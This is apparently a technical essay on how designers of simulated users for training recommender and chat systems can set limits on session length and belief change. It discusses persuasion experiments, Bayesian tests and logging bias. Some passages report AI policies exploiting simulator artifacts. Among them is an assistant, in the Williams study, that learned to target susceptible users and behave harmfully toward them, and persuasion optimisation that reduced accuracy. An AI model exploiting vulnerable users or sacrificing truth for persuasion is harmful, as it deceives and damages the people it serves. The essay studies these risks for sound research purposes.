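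KuaiSim treats each calendar day as one session, which joins a morning visit to an evening one and splits a visit that runs past midnight. This gives especially odd results for MovieLens, because in one day a user can easily rate 60 films they saw years ago. A cap based on those sessions would reflect how people enter ratings, so it would be of little use for limiting viewing time.

Session lengths tend to have a long tail, with many short sessions and a few very long ones. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, analyzed 2,790 conversations between a sales chatbot and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The median conversation had 16 turns and the longest had 80. A cap near the median would cut off about half of these customers, while a cap at 80 would let a policy keep every simulated customer talking for as long as the longest real conversation. Choosing a percentile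 between the two requires deciding which users to represent.

Researchers often remove the shortest sessions before they fit a user model. Friese and colleagues kept only 200 of the 1,257 sessions in one dataset, because most had too few interactions to be informative. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, excluded conversations in which the user sent a single message. Both choices suit the studies' purposes, but they exclude the people who left soonest, so a leaving probability estimated from the remaining data will probably be too low.

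Session logs can underrepresent long sessions because recording may stop before they end. Suppose a log covers one hour, sessions start at random times within it, and half last 10 minutes and half last 45. The end of the recording cuts off one in six of the short sessions but three in four of the long ones. Discarding incomplete sessions leaves a sample that is 77% short sessions, and treating them as complete underestimates their length. A better method is to estimate, for each minute of a session, the share of remaining users who leave. An incomplete session then counts as evidence that the user stayed at least until the recording stopped. These estimates can also set the leaving probability in a user model.

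### Language-model users who stay too long

Language models that simulate users need a way to end the conversation, usually a special marker they can write in place of a reply. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulators ended real chatbot conversations at the same point as the person had. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, falls both when a simulator stops too early and when it misses a real ending. Ordinary assistants prompted to act as users scored between 3 and 15, although the prompt told them to stop once they had what they wanted. A model trained on the user's side of real conversations scored 63.54.

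A user model trained on real conversations can also leave too soon. Gul and colleagues show one ending a conversation before it has told the assistant everything its task requires. They gave their own user model a reward of 0.2 for ending the conversation after stating all its requirements and a penalty of 0.2 for ending it earlier. It received neither if it never ended the conversation, which in training stopped after five user turns. This scheme suits a test of whether an assistant can complete a task, but it ignores how well the assistant has answered. It would penalize a simulated user for giving up on a useless assistant after two messages if some requirements were still unstated, even though this is normal behavior for a person.

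Simulated shoppers also seem less likely than real ones to leave without buying anything. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), language models acting as customers added a product to the cart in 76 of 80 sessions. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), 86% of 31,865 sessions by real online shoppers ended without a purchase. The comparison is loose, since the simulated customers had assigned shopping tasks and adding a product to a cart is not the same as paying for it. But the assigned tasks may be part of the problem, because a simulated customer who has been told to buy something never has to decide whether to buy at all.

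Chen's study uses conversations with real customers instead of assigned tasks. The customers were parents looking for a match for their adult children, and 793 of the 2,790 conversations ended in a verified payment. Chen selected 374 conversations, about half of them with eventual buyers, and stopped each at up to three points. At each point, a language model received the conversation so far and the parent's demographic profile, and wrote the parent's next message. Another language model then classified both the real and the simulated message by how close the customer seemed to buying, from resisting to deciding.

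| Customer's eventual decision | Messages classified as | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not buy | Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Did not buy | Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Bought | Resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Bought | Considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulator showed about half as much resistance as the real customers who did not buy. Where one parent wrote "Busy," the simulated parent asked about the price. On a five-level scale of closeness to buying, the simulator overstated non-buyers' interest by 0.40 levels and buyers' by 0.09. Chen calls the match for buyers nearly exact, which is true of that average, but the simulator also made buyers seem to deliberate more than they did. A simulator based on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced almost the same gap between buyers and non-buyers.

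Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive did not remove the gap. Its error for non-buyers fell to 0.10 levels, but it now understated buyers' interest by 0.19, even though its average over all customers looked almost perfect. The instruction made the simulated customers more resistant in general, without making the model better at identifying which customers should resist.

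The study is more limited than its title suggests. It covers one service, and Chen did not check the classifications against human judgment. More importantly, it tests single messages at points where the real customer had replied, so the test never covered whether the simulator would reply or fall silent. The figures therefore measure resistance within a conversation, not how long a complete simulated conversation would last. In separate work, Tennenholtz and colleagues found that their prompted users talked for twice as many turns as real ones.

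The errors were largest after sales pressure. After a pitch, real customers showed that they were considering the offer in 45.3% of their messages, while simulated customers did so in 75.2% of theirs. Chen did not train a policy on the simulated customers, but a policy rewarded for signs of interest would learn to pitch too often. A cap on the number of turns would not correct this, because it ends every conversation at the same point and the policy still earns reward for false interest before then. Chen suggests either training simulators on the conversations of real customers who left, or adding a separate model of each customer's willingness that controls how cooperative the simulated customer is.

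## Limits on changes in belief and preference

A user model also needs a rule for how each item changes what the simulated person likes or believes, and the shape of that rule can itself act as a limit. The simulated users in SlateQ have not only a time budget but also an interest in each of 20 topics, which runs from −1 (completely uninterested) to 1 (fully interested). When a user opens a document, their interest *I* in its topic moves up or down by

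*y*·|*I*|·(1 − |*I*|)

Ie and colleagues set *y* to 0.3. The step is largest at 0.5 and −0.5, where it is 0.075, so no single document can change an interest by more than that. A random draw decides the direction, and it favors the side the interest is already on:

| Strength of the interest | Size of the step | Chance that the interest grows stronger | Average change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
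| 0.1 | 0.027 | 55% | +0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 75% | +0.038 |
| 0.9 | 0.027 | 95% | +0.024 |

An entrenched interest of 0.9 therefore moves about a third as far as a moderate one. Ie and colleagues wanted entrenched interests to change less than neutral ones, but their formula does this only above 0.5. Below 0.5, the steps shrink as the interest approaches zero, and an interest of exactly zero never moves. An interest can't change sign because a step toward zero covers at most 30% of the distance, so a simulated user who starts out slightly averse to a topic can never come to like it, however good its documents are.

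Ie and colleagues call the rule stylized, and they did not estimate it from data. They used it so that a recommender could gain by steering users toward topics with better documents. The 0.075 figure is a property of the curve they chose for that purpose, so it gives designers no empirical basis for a plausibility limit.

### Ignoring distant views

The step in SlateQ depends on the user's own position. In bounded-confidence models of opinion, it depends on the distance between the user and the message, and people ignore views too far from their own. Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues described such a model in 2000, and Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, list it among the mathematical models against which researchers check simulated debates. In the original model two people meet and both adjust. For a reader with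 opinion *x* and an article that takes position *m*, the rule becomes

*x*′ = *x* + μ(*m* − *x*) if |*m* − *x*| ≤ ε, and *x*′ = *x* otherwise

Here ε is the largest gap between an article's position and the reader's at which the article still influences the reader, and μ is the share of that gap that one article closes. With ε = 0.2 and μ = 0.25, no article moves the reader by more than 0.05. An article at 0.9 has no effect on a reader at 0.5, but one at 0.7 moves them to 0.55. The threshold does not prevent gradual persuasion. A policy that always picks an article 0.2 ahead of the reader takes them from 0.5 to 0.8 in six steps.

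Real people seem open to persuasion by views they oppose. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and human persuaders argue for policies in text conversations. Among people who opposed the policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the type of persuader. Conversations had a median of six turns, so people could have changed their views in stages, and the result doesn't refute a threshold for single messages. But a user model in which opponents can't be persuaded would fail to show a susceptibility that many people have.

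### The Bayesian yardstick

Caps and thresholds like these need a standard of comparison, which for beliefs is usually Bayesian updating, the rule that probability theory prescribes for learning from evidence. If a person gives a statement the probability π, the rule multiplies the odds π/(1 − π) by the probability of the evidence if the statement is true, divided by its probability if the statement is false. Suppose someone who gives the statement a probability of 0.5 is about to see the result of a test that is right 70% of the time. A positive result will raise her probability to 0.7, and a negative one will lower it to 0.3. She considers both results equally likely, so her average belief after the test is 0.5, the same as before.

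A Bayesian never expects her belief to drift in a particular direction, because if she expected tomorrow's evidence to make her more confident on average, she would already be more confident today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

Her expectation is correct only if she understands how the evidence reaches her. Suppose a recommender has articles on both sides of a statement but shows only the favorable ones. A reader who knows this learns nothing from seeing another favorable article, since she would have seen one whether or not the statement was true. If she instead takes the articles for a random sample, she becomes more confident each time. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a result by Levy and colleagues on a related error, in which people treat overlapping messages as independent. A sender who exploits this error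 can produce any pattern of final beliefs, whatever the truth.

Drift also looks different to someone who knows whether the statement is true. If the statement in the example is true, the test will come out positive 70% of the time, and the person's average belief afterwards will be 0.58 because she has learned from the test. To check a user model for drift, a designer therefore has to average over many statements, with true and false ones in the proportions that the starting beliefs imply.

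Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a second test from the same property. They measure the uncertainty of a yes-or-no belief as π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a belief of 0.5 and zero at certainty. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in the belief. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This is because, when a belief goes from π to π′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2π − 1)(π − π′), which averages zero if the belief has no expected drift.

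Their example is a person who watches two fair coin tosses and tracks the probability of two heads. Her estimate starts at 0.25, where uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, her estimate drops to 0 and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If it is heads, her estimate rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty.

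Uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so someone who starts at 0.5 has an expected total movement of at most 0.25, no matter how many messages she reads. One person's total may exceed that by chance, but Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the answer has less than a 5% chance of a total above 2.69.

Bayesian updating limits how often large changes in belief happen, but not the size of a single change. A Bayesian who sees conclusive proof goes from 0.5 to 1 at once. But a belief of 0.05 can rise to certainty at most 5% of the time. If half of a designer's simulated skeptics end up convinced, either they started with wrong beliefs about the world or they are not Bayesians.

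### A steady push

A policy that raises a simulated user's belief by exactly 0.05 per turn satisfies a per-step cap of 0.05. The table compares two invented users whose beliefs rise this way with an invented Bayesian user who starts at 0.5 and receives conclusive evidence that is equally likely to point either way.

| Simulated belief | Largest step | Average drift per turn | Total movement | Fall in uncertainty |
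|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.5 to 1 in ten turns | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in eight turns | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Jumps once from 0.5 to 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both pushed users stay within the size cap but fail the no-drift test, because the direction of every step is predictable. The Bayesian user exceeds the size cap but passes all the other tests.

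The movement test is much less useful against a push of this kind. The first user becomes certain with a tenth of the movement that a Bayesian would need on average, which would show up in data from many such users. The second user ends as uncertain as they began, and their movement of 0.02 is barely above the expected zero. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting drift toward one particular answer, and that no single stream of very small changes can reject Bayesian updating. Turning their bound into a limit would not help either, because a cap of 0.25 on total movement would allow a hundred steps of 0.05, ten times as many as the first user needs to reach certainty.

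*Martingale Score* (2025) tests language models by regressing each change in belief on the belief before it. A positive slope means that strong beliefs tend to grow stronger, which the paper calls entrenchment. But a push of 0.05 that is the same for everyone produces a slope of zero and appears only in the constant term, so a drift test meant to catch a persuasive policy should include that term too.

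Noise affects these tests differently. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies both tests to language models, corrects for random error in measured beliefs, which inflates movement. If each measurement has an error with variance σ², the error adds 2σ² to the expected total movement at every step. An error with a standard deviation of 0.05 adds 0.005 per step, twice as much as a real change of 0.05. A simulated user that answers the same question slightly differently each time can therefore look volatile even if its stance hasn't changed.

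The Bayesian tests also apply only to probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a person's reported expectation of a quantity, such as next year's inflation, can move by any amount and still be consistent with Bayesian updating, unless something is known about the range of possible values. Neither a simulated user's interest value in SlateQ nor a rating of how much someone supports a policy is a probability, so the bound of 0.25 does not apply to them. Designers need another standard for preferences, such as how much preferences change without a recommender's influence.

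### How people depart from the yardstick

People don't update their beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, so a simulated user that passed every test of Bayesian updating would be unrealistic. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths about a question with two equally likely answers. People overreacted to evidence that pointed to the right answer less than 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger evidence. Under the fitted curve, evidence that is right 90% of the time moves a person's belief from 0.5 to only about 0.83, instead of the justified 0.9. Evidence that is right 51% of the time moves it to about 0.52, twice the justified change.

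A cap on the size of belief changes would not prevent overreaction to weak evidence, because the changes involved are so small. A policy could then exploit this by supplying a stream of nearly worthless arguments, and real people would be susceptible too. Twenty such arguments would probably have less than twenty times the effect of one, because in a further treatment people underreacted to the number of signals they received.

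Outside the laboratory, people tend to revise their beliefs too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 forecasters who repeatedly revised predictions about nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, which supports setting the amount of belief movement separately for each simulated person. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found a far greater excess in a survey of Americans' wage expectations, where movement was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain it. Because the excess in humans ranges from 20% to 418% across these studies, comparing movement with uncertainty reduction can identify an odd user model but doesn't show where to set a cap.

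Designers can build known departures into the update rule. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use several formulas from psychology and economics. The simplest describes a conservative person, who ends up between the old belief π and the Bayesian answer π*:

π′ = χπ + (1 − χ)π*

A larger χ means a more stubborn person. Another formula raises the prior and the evidence to separate powers, which can make a person over- or underreact to either. Cheng and colleagues had language models play a court hearing evidence from historical London trials and told them which formula to follow. Large models could roughly follow it from the prompt, but small ones needed training. The researchers also trained small models as persuaders. Persuaders trained on a mixture of simulated courts shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more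 than those trained only on Bayesian ones, even when GPT-5-mini played the court. The study did not test these trained persuaders on people.

The conservative formula limits belief change by shrinking every reaction, but Azrieli and Das prove that it also lets a sender shift a person's average belief, which is impossible with a Bayesian. This takes more than one message, because after a single message the average still equals the starting belief. Suppose χ = 0.8 and the sender can prove whether a statement is true. Someone who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.6 if the proof is favorable and 0.4 if it is not. The sender repeats a favorable proof until the belief is close to 1, but stops after an unfavorable one, leaving the belief at 0.4. If the statement is equally likely to be true or false, the final belief averages about 0.7. A Bayesian would move straight to 1 or 0, and neither repetition nor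 silence could shift her average from 0.5.

A designer who weakens every reaction of the simulated users may reward a policy for choosing when to stop showing evidence. Azrieli and Das's result is a theorem about a sender who can freely choose the evidence, and nobody has shown that a trained recommender learns this tactic. Whether the tactic would count as an artifact of the simulation depends on whether real people respond to repetition as the formula assumes.

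### Too many small changes

Pohl and colleagues compared human and simulated changes of opinion person by person. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each person read three Reddit comments on a topic and gave their view again, which produced 1,173 before-and-after pairs. Six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant. The models received the person's first answer, demographic details and personality scores, along with the same comments.

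Pohl and colleagues detected no overall bias in the direction of the simulated answers for five of the six models. However, the models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. The average change was only slightly larger for the models, so a designer who checked only the average would see little difference.

A cap on the size of each change would not correct this difference, because it would remove large changes that people do make and keep small ones that they mostly don't. Suppose that 70 of 100 real readers don't change their views and 30 move by two points, while 65 of 100 simulated readers move by one point and the rest don't move. The average changes are similar, at 0.60 and 0.65 points. A one-point cap would not affect the simulated readers, but it would halve the average change to 0.30 points in a user model that copied the real readers perfectly.

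A more realistic rule would first decide whether the person changes their mind at all, and only then how far. The designer must also choose whether to make the first decision for every message or only once for each person and topic. If it is made for every message, with a 30% chance of change, a policy that sends five messages has an 83% chance of at least one success. If it is made only once, repeated messages have no added effect on people who were set not to change. Pohl and colleagues tested each person once per topic, so their data cannot show which option is more realistic. The coarse scale may also hide some small changes in people's views, since a reader who becomes slightly less sure will often tick the same box.

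The models needed people's real first answers. When they had to guess these from the personal details, all six produced unrealistic starting views and then unrealistic final ones. In a long simulated session, only the first update can start from a real person's view, because each later one starts from the model's previous output. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may build up this way, though they tested only a single update.

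Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, using social pressure instead of arguments. Their 341 participants rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, saw how others had rated them, and could revise their answers. Simulated versions of the same participants generally changed their answers more. With 11 of 12 language models, the changes also followed the group more closely than people's did, and the difference was statistically significant for eight. The exception, a small Qwen model, barely responded to the group. Most of these simulated users would overreact to a recommender that shows popular opinions, and each change might well be small enough for a cap to allow.

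Simulated users' opinions can also drift toward the underlying language model's default view, the one it gives with no context. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), one agent in each simulated social network spent ten rounds promoting a policy to the others. In the sparser networks, 69% to 83% of the others moved at least 0.10 in its direction on a scale from 0 to 1. When a second agent argued the opposite case, average opinions ended much closer to the model's default view. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have moved as much. The pull toward a model's default view comes from the software, like the drift in Akbar and colleagues' simulated groups, which a per-step cap could only delay.

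### Which messages work, and when people push back

Even a user model that changes its views as often and as much as people do may be persuaded by different messages than the person it simulates. Pohl and colleagues asked people and models to rank the comments by how convincing they were, and found practically no correlation between a person's ranking and that of the model simulating them. People disagreed widely, but the models tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person they were simulating.

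In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested whether language models are persuaded by the same replies as people. They used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the replies that changed their view. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same posts, and asked eight models to play the original poster. The models' agreement with the real outcomes was slight, between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their error rates were similar, at 41% to 46%, but they erred in opposite directions. GLM-4.7 mostly rejected replies that had worked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted replies that had failed.

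The models also responded more to replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas real posters responded more to replies that brought in new material. The models gave less weight than people to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. A policy trained on such users would learn to rephrase what the user had already written. Capping the size of belief changes would reduce the reward for each message without changing which messages the policy learned to produce.

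Resistance is even harder to capture with a cap. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, and compared the user's next message with one that a language model wrote in their place. Pushback meant doubting, disputing or rejecting what the assistant had said, or insisting on the user's own position.

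| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users objected more than twice as often to a challenge as to an endorsement. Luna, unlike the other simulators, did not distinguish between the two. The ratio for the two Claude models was close to that of real users, although Opus objected more than twice as often as real users in both situations. The Claude figures come from a smaller sample of about 200 conversations, in which the real users behaved much like the rest. Some of Luna's replies after a challenge claimed that the assistant had misunderstood, which may be an indirect form of insistence. Counting half of these replies as pushback only partly closes the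 gap with real users.

Luna's reactions depended on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a position that a language-model judge considered wrong, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users, and often corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. An assistant that flatters people's mistaken beliefs would therefore meet much more resistance from Luna than from real users. Luna lacks real users' susceptibility to this flattery, and a plausibility limit cannot add it because it can only remove reactions. Huang instructed Luna to rely only on what the user had shown they knew. This restored some of the difference between its reactions to challenges and endorsements, but Luna still disputed challenges it judged mistaken.

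These comparisons rest on judgments by language models, and Huang did not assign the assistant's stance at random. Separate evidence suggests that people are poor at noticing errors. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

### How far conversations with AI move people

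Experiments on persuasion offer the most direct evidence on how large simulated belief changes should be. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference in average final ratings between people the model tried to persuade and a control group. In the last of the three experiments, it ranged from 8.6 points for an older version of GPT-4o to 11.8 for a newer one. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote.

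The 2026 experiments found slightly larger effects with newer models. In the first two studies, AI moved people 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved them 8.3 points. The conversations had a median of six turns, so the AI's effect was a little over two points per turn. A cap of five points per turn would allow a simulated user to move 30 points in six turns, more than twice the AI's average effect.

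The amount of text in a turn matters too. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' length and speed, about 55 words every 92 seconds, its effect fell by 4.2 points, although conversations had almost as many turns. A cap on change per turn that suits short replies could therefore be too low for long ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study also tested how much optimization increases a model's effect on real people's beliefs. The researchers trained a model to predict belief change from more than 56,000 conversations, then used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added an average of 2.3 points to the effect of two open Llama models, and about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already refined. Giving the persuader personal information about its partner added 0.4 points.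 If training in simulation multiplies an assistant's average effect several times, or if tailoring messages to a profile doubles it, a likely explanation is an artifact of the simulation. The gain could also be real, because reinforcement learning over whole conversations searches more widely than a choice among a dozen replies.

The methods that produced these gains in persuasiveness also made the models less accurate. A user model that penalizes false claims as strongly as Luna does would also fail to reproduce the incentive to sacrifice accuracy for persuasiveness.

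Much of the effect fades. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of it remained. Costello and colleagues (2024), who used conversations with AI to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, followed people for two months. The longest follow-up, in the 2026 experiments, took place after five to ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

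A user model in which persuasion never fades will overstate what a policy gains from persuading users early, but a constant rate of decay also fits these figures badly. If people kept 40% of the effect each month, only 1% would remain after five months, whereas the later study found about 14% after a median of ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, so their results can't be treated as points on one decay curve, but they suggest that a large part of the change disappears quickly and a small part lasts.

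### Averages and individuals

All of these effects are averages. A mean change of 13 points could come from everyone moving 13 points, or from one person in four moving 52 and the rest not moving at all. The two groups in Moore and colleagues' belief records suggest something closer to the second, as does the finding that nearly half of initial opponents ended up on the other side. An average effect is still a good check on the average of a simulated population.

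Individual changes are harder to interpret than averages because people's ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the conversation. A control group removes this variation from the average effect, since it affects both groups alike. It can't remove it from one person's recorded change, because we can't observe how that person would have answered without the conversation. If a designer sets a cap at the 95th percentile of recorded changes, careless answers account for some of the change the cap allows. An optimizer could then make simulated users change with every message by an amount that real people show only by accident.

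The participants were also volunteers who had agreed to one or a few conversations, with a persuader who did not learn from their reactions over weeks. The experiments therefore provide little basis for setting a cumulative limit over many sessions.

Limiting how much a simulated user's beliefs can change may not limit what the user does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the kinds of conversation that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing, and the two effects were uncorrelated across conditions. If a policy is rewarded for signatures, purchases or clicks, a simulated user whose opinions barely change can still produce as many as the response model allows.

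## What behavioral data can justify

A designer who has records of real sessions or belief changes still needs a rule for turning them into a limit. The limit could be the largest value in the records, a high percentile, or a value taken from a curve fitted to the data. These rules can give very different limits from the same records.

### From records to a number

In a hypothetical video app, session lengths follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The median is 10 minutes, and the natural logarithm of the length has a standard deviation of 1. The longest session is typically about 2 hours in a sample of 100 sessions, 7.5 hours in 10,000 and almost 21 hours in a million. A limit set at the observed maximum therefore loosens as the company collects more data, even though its users behave no differently. A single bad record, such as a phone left playing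 overnight, can also determine the limit.

The 99th percentile of session length is about 102 minutes whatever the sample size, apart from sampling error. But the data give no reason to choose the 99th percentile as the limit over the 95th or the 99.9th. Suppose a fault in the user model makes some simulated sessions equally likely to last any length of time from 40 to 240 minutes. The table shows how many real and faulty sessions would exceed each possible limit.

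| Limit | Minutes | Real sessions above it, out of 10,000 | Faulty sessions above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 52 | 500 | 94% |
| 99th percentile | 102 | 100 | 69% |
| 99.9th percentile | 220 | 10 | 10% |
| Typical maximum of 10,000 sessions | 452 | 0 | 0% |

Moving the limit from the 99th to the 95th percentile catches another 25 of every 100 faulty sessions but excludes 400 more real ones. Even the tightest limit in the table doesn't repair the fault, because if the program cuts sessions off at 52 minutes, most of the faulty ones still last five times as long as the median real session.

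A fitted distribution helps estimate a high percentile when the sample is too small to measure it directly. Only about one session in 1,000 lies above the 99.9th percentile, so a direct estimate from a small sample depends mostly on chance. But the fitted value depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A Weibull distribution, another common model of durations, can have the same median and 95th percentile as the lognormal one above, but its 99.9th percentile is then 132 minutes instead of 220, and its 99.99th is 183 instead of 412. In 1,000 sessions, about five would last longer than 132 minutes under the lognormal curve and one under the Weibull, so a difference of about four sessions could determine which limit is chosen.

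The designer has to decide what the percentile counts, as well as where one session ends and the next begins. If only 1% of sessions exceed a certain length, someone who opens the app once a day, and whose sessions vary as much as everyone else's, would still exceed it three or four times a year. A hard limit at that length would rule out something that ordinary users do regularly. A limit at any percentile would also fail to correct behavior below it, such as the surplus of small opinion changes in the study of 391 people.

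### Who is above the 99th percentile

Losing the hundred real sessions above the 99th percentile may matter more than their number suggests, because the people behind them may have something in common. In the therapy-like conversations of Williams and colleagues, the assistant learned to target the susceptible 2% of users. Its background notes implied that these people were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users appeared independent.

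The assistant could also target susceptible users without such revealing notes. In further tests, half of the users were susceptible. When the notes differed only in whether a user liked red or blue, the assistant learned to target the susceptible group even faster than before. In another test, both groups started with identical information, so the assistant could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

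Suppose a designer measures how strongly each of 10,000 people responds to harmful encouragement, then sets a limit at the 99th percentile. If 2% are susceptible and have the strongest responses, 100 of these 200 people are above the limit. Removing everyone above it would erase half of the susceptible group, and clipping would reduce that half's responses to roughly the group's median. These effects are hypothetical, since Williams and colleagues did not train an assistant under such a limit. A designer who sees only the distribution cannot tell whether its top 1% consists of measurement errors or of people whom an assistant could exploit.

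### What the logging policy leaves out

Even perfect records describe only how people behaved with the logging policy, the system running at the time. The limit has to hold under a new policy, which training pushes toward whatever raises the reward.

Suppose the invented video app rarely showed two cliffhangers in a row, and 99% of sessions ended within 102 minutes. If a new policy shows only cliffhangers, the old records can't tell us whether real people would stay longer or leave sooner. They might stay for three hours, and a 102-minute limit would hide a real susceptibility. Or they could tire of cliffhangers and leave after 20 minutes, and the limit would allow sessions about five times too long.

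Researchers have tried to correct for the logging policy by reweighting its data. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) warned that a simulator built directly from one policy's logs inherits a selection bias. Its training method gives each logged sequence the weight

ω = ∏ₖ π(*i*ₖ | *s*ₖ) / π_b(*i*ₖ | *s*ₖ)

where π is the new policy, π_b is the logging policy, *i*ₖ is the item shown at step *k* and *s*ₖ is the user's state. The more likely the new policy is to produce a sequence, relative to the old one, the more that sequence counts. If the new policy is twice as likely to choose each of ten items, the weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The method restrains very large weights so that a few sequences don't dominate, but this reduces the influence of the sequences most typical of the new policy. No weight can make up for a sequence that the logging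 policy never produced.

Other corrections have the same limitation. *State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation* (2022) describes SOFA, a simulator that adjusts for people's tendency to rate popular items and items they expect to enjoy. This makes estimates of what people like less biased, but it doesn't show how they would react to a much more forceful recommender.

Errors can also grow with session length. Tennenholtz and colleagues analyzed user models that follow a label assigned to a whole conversation, and tested them with a different policy from the one that produced the data. They proved that the variance of the evaluation depends on the product of the mismatch ratios at each step. If these ratios were independent, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1, the variance of the product would be 0.6 after five steps and 116 after 50. Such a model therefore gives the least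 reliable evidence in long sessions, where a cumulative limit matters most.

Simulators can misjudge even an ordinary change of policy. *UserArena* (2026) tests eight simulators against an experiment in which a shopping service tried two ranking policies on real customers. The researchers ran the same two policies on 10,000 simulated users and measured the difference in click-through rate. The simulated difference ranged from 0.004 to 2.15 times the real one, and the closest simulator produced 0.71 times the real difference. Only the two simulators based on GPT-6 models exaggerated the effect. The comparison covers a single pair of policies, and the same simulators might do better or worse on another. But a cap based on the records of one policy would not have revealed which simulators overreacted to the other.

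### Data from several policies

The music-service study in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* addresses this problem as one of counterfactual robustness, a user model's ability to predict responses to policies it has no data on. The researchers warn that a model trained on one policy's logs often lacks this ability, and they recommend training on data from several policies so that the model learns patterns that hold under all of them. Large services already run many policies and experiments, but nobody knows how many are needed.

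The main test used only data from the previous policy, and the model still did well. The new policy favored artists that users were more likely to select.

| Source | Users | Change in artists selected | Change in artists viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% | −1.02% |
| Live experiment | 134,000 | −0.76% | −1.25% |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% | −0.78% |

The simulation came closer to the results after launch than the live experiment did. The live experiment was too small to estimate the change in selections precisely, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.05% to +3.04%. However, changes of around 1% suggest that users behaved almost the same under both policies. The researchers attribute their success partly to varied data and partly to the new policy being "not radically different" from the earlier ones. A policy that has learned to exploit a simulator artifact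 is likely to differ radically from earlier ones.

The evidence on session length is weaker. The researchers later compared three versions of another policy in simulation and in a large live test. The simulation ranked them correctly by the number of artists selected, but not by the number viewed, their measure of session length. For one version, it predicted a 0.75% increase in artists viewed, while the live test showed a 0.29% decrease. The margins of error overlap, so the discrepancy may be due to chance. The researchers also cut off logged sessions at 300 artists, so the model could not learn from anything later in a session.

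They suggest using the user model's internal representation to measure how far a new policy is from those in the training data, and trusting predictions less as that distance grows. A plausibility limit could carry a similar qualification. The designer would state the range of policies for which the data support a limit of 102 minutes, rather than state that people never stay longer.

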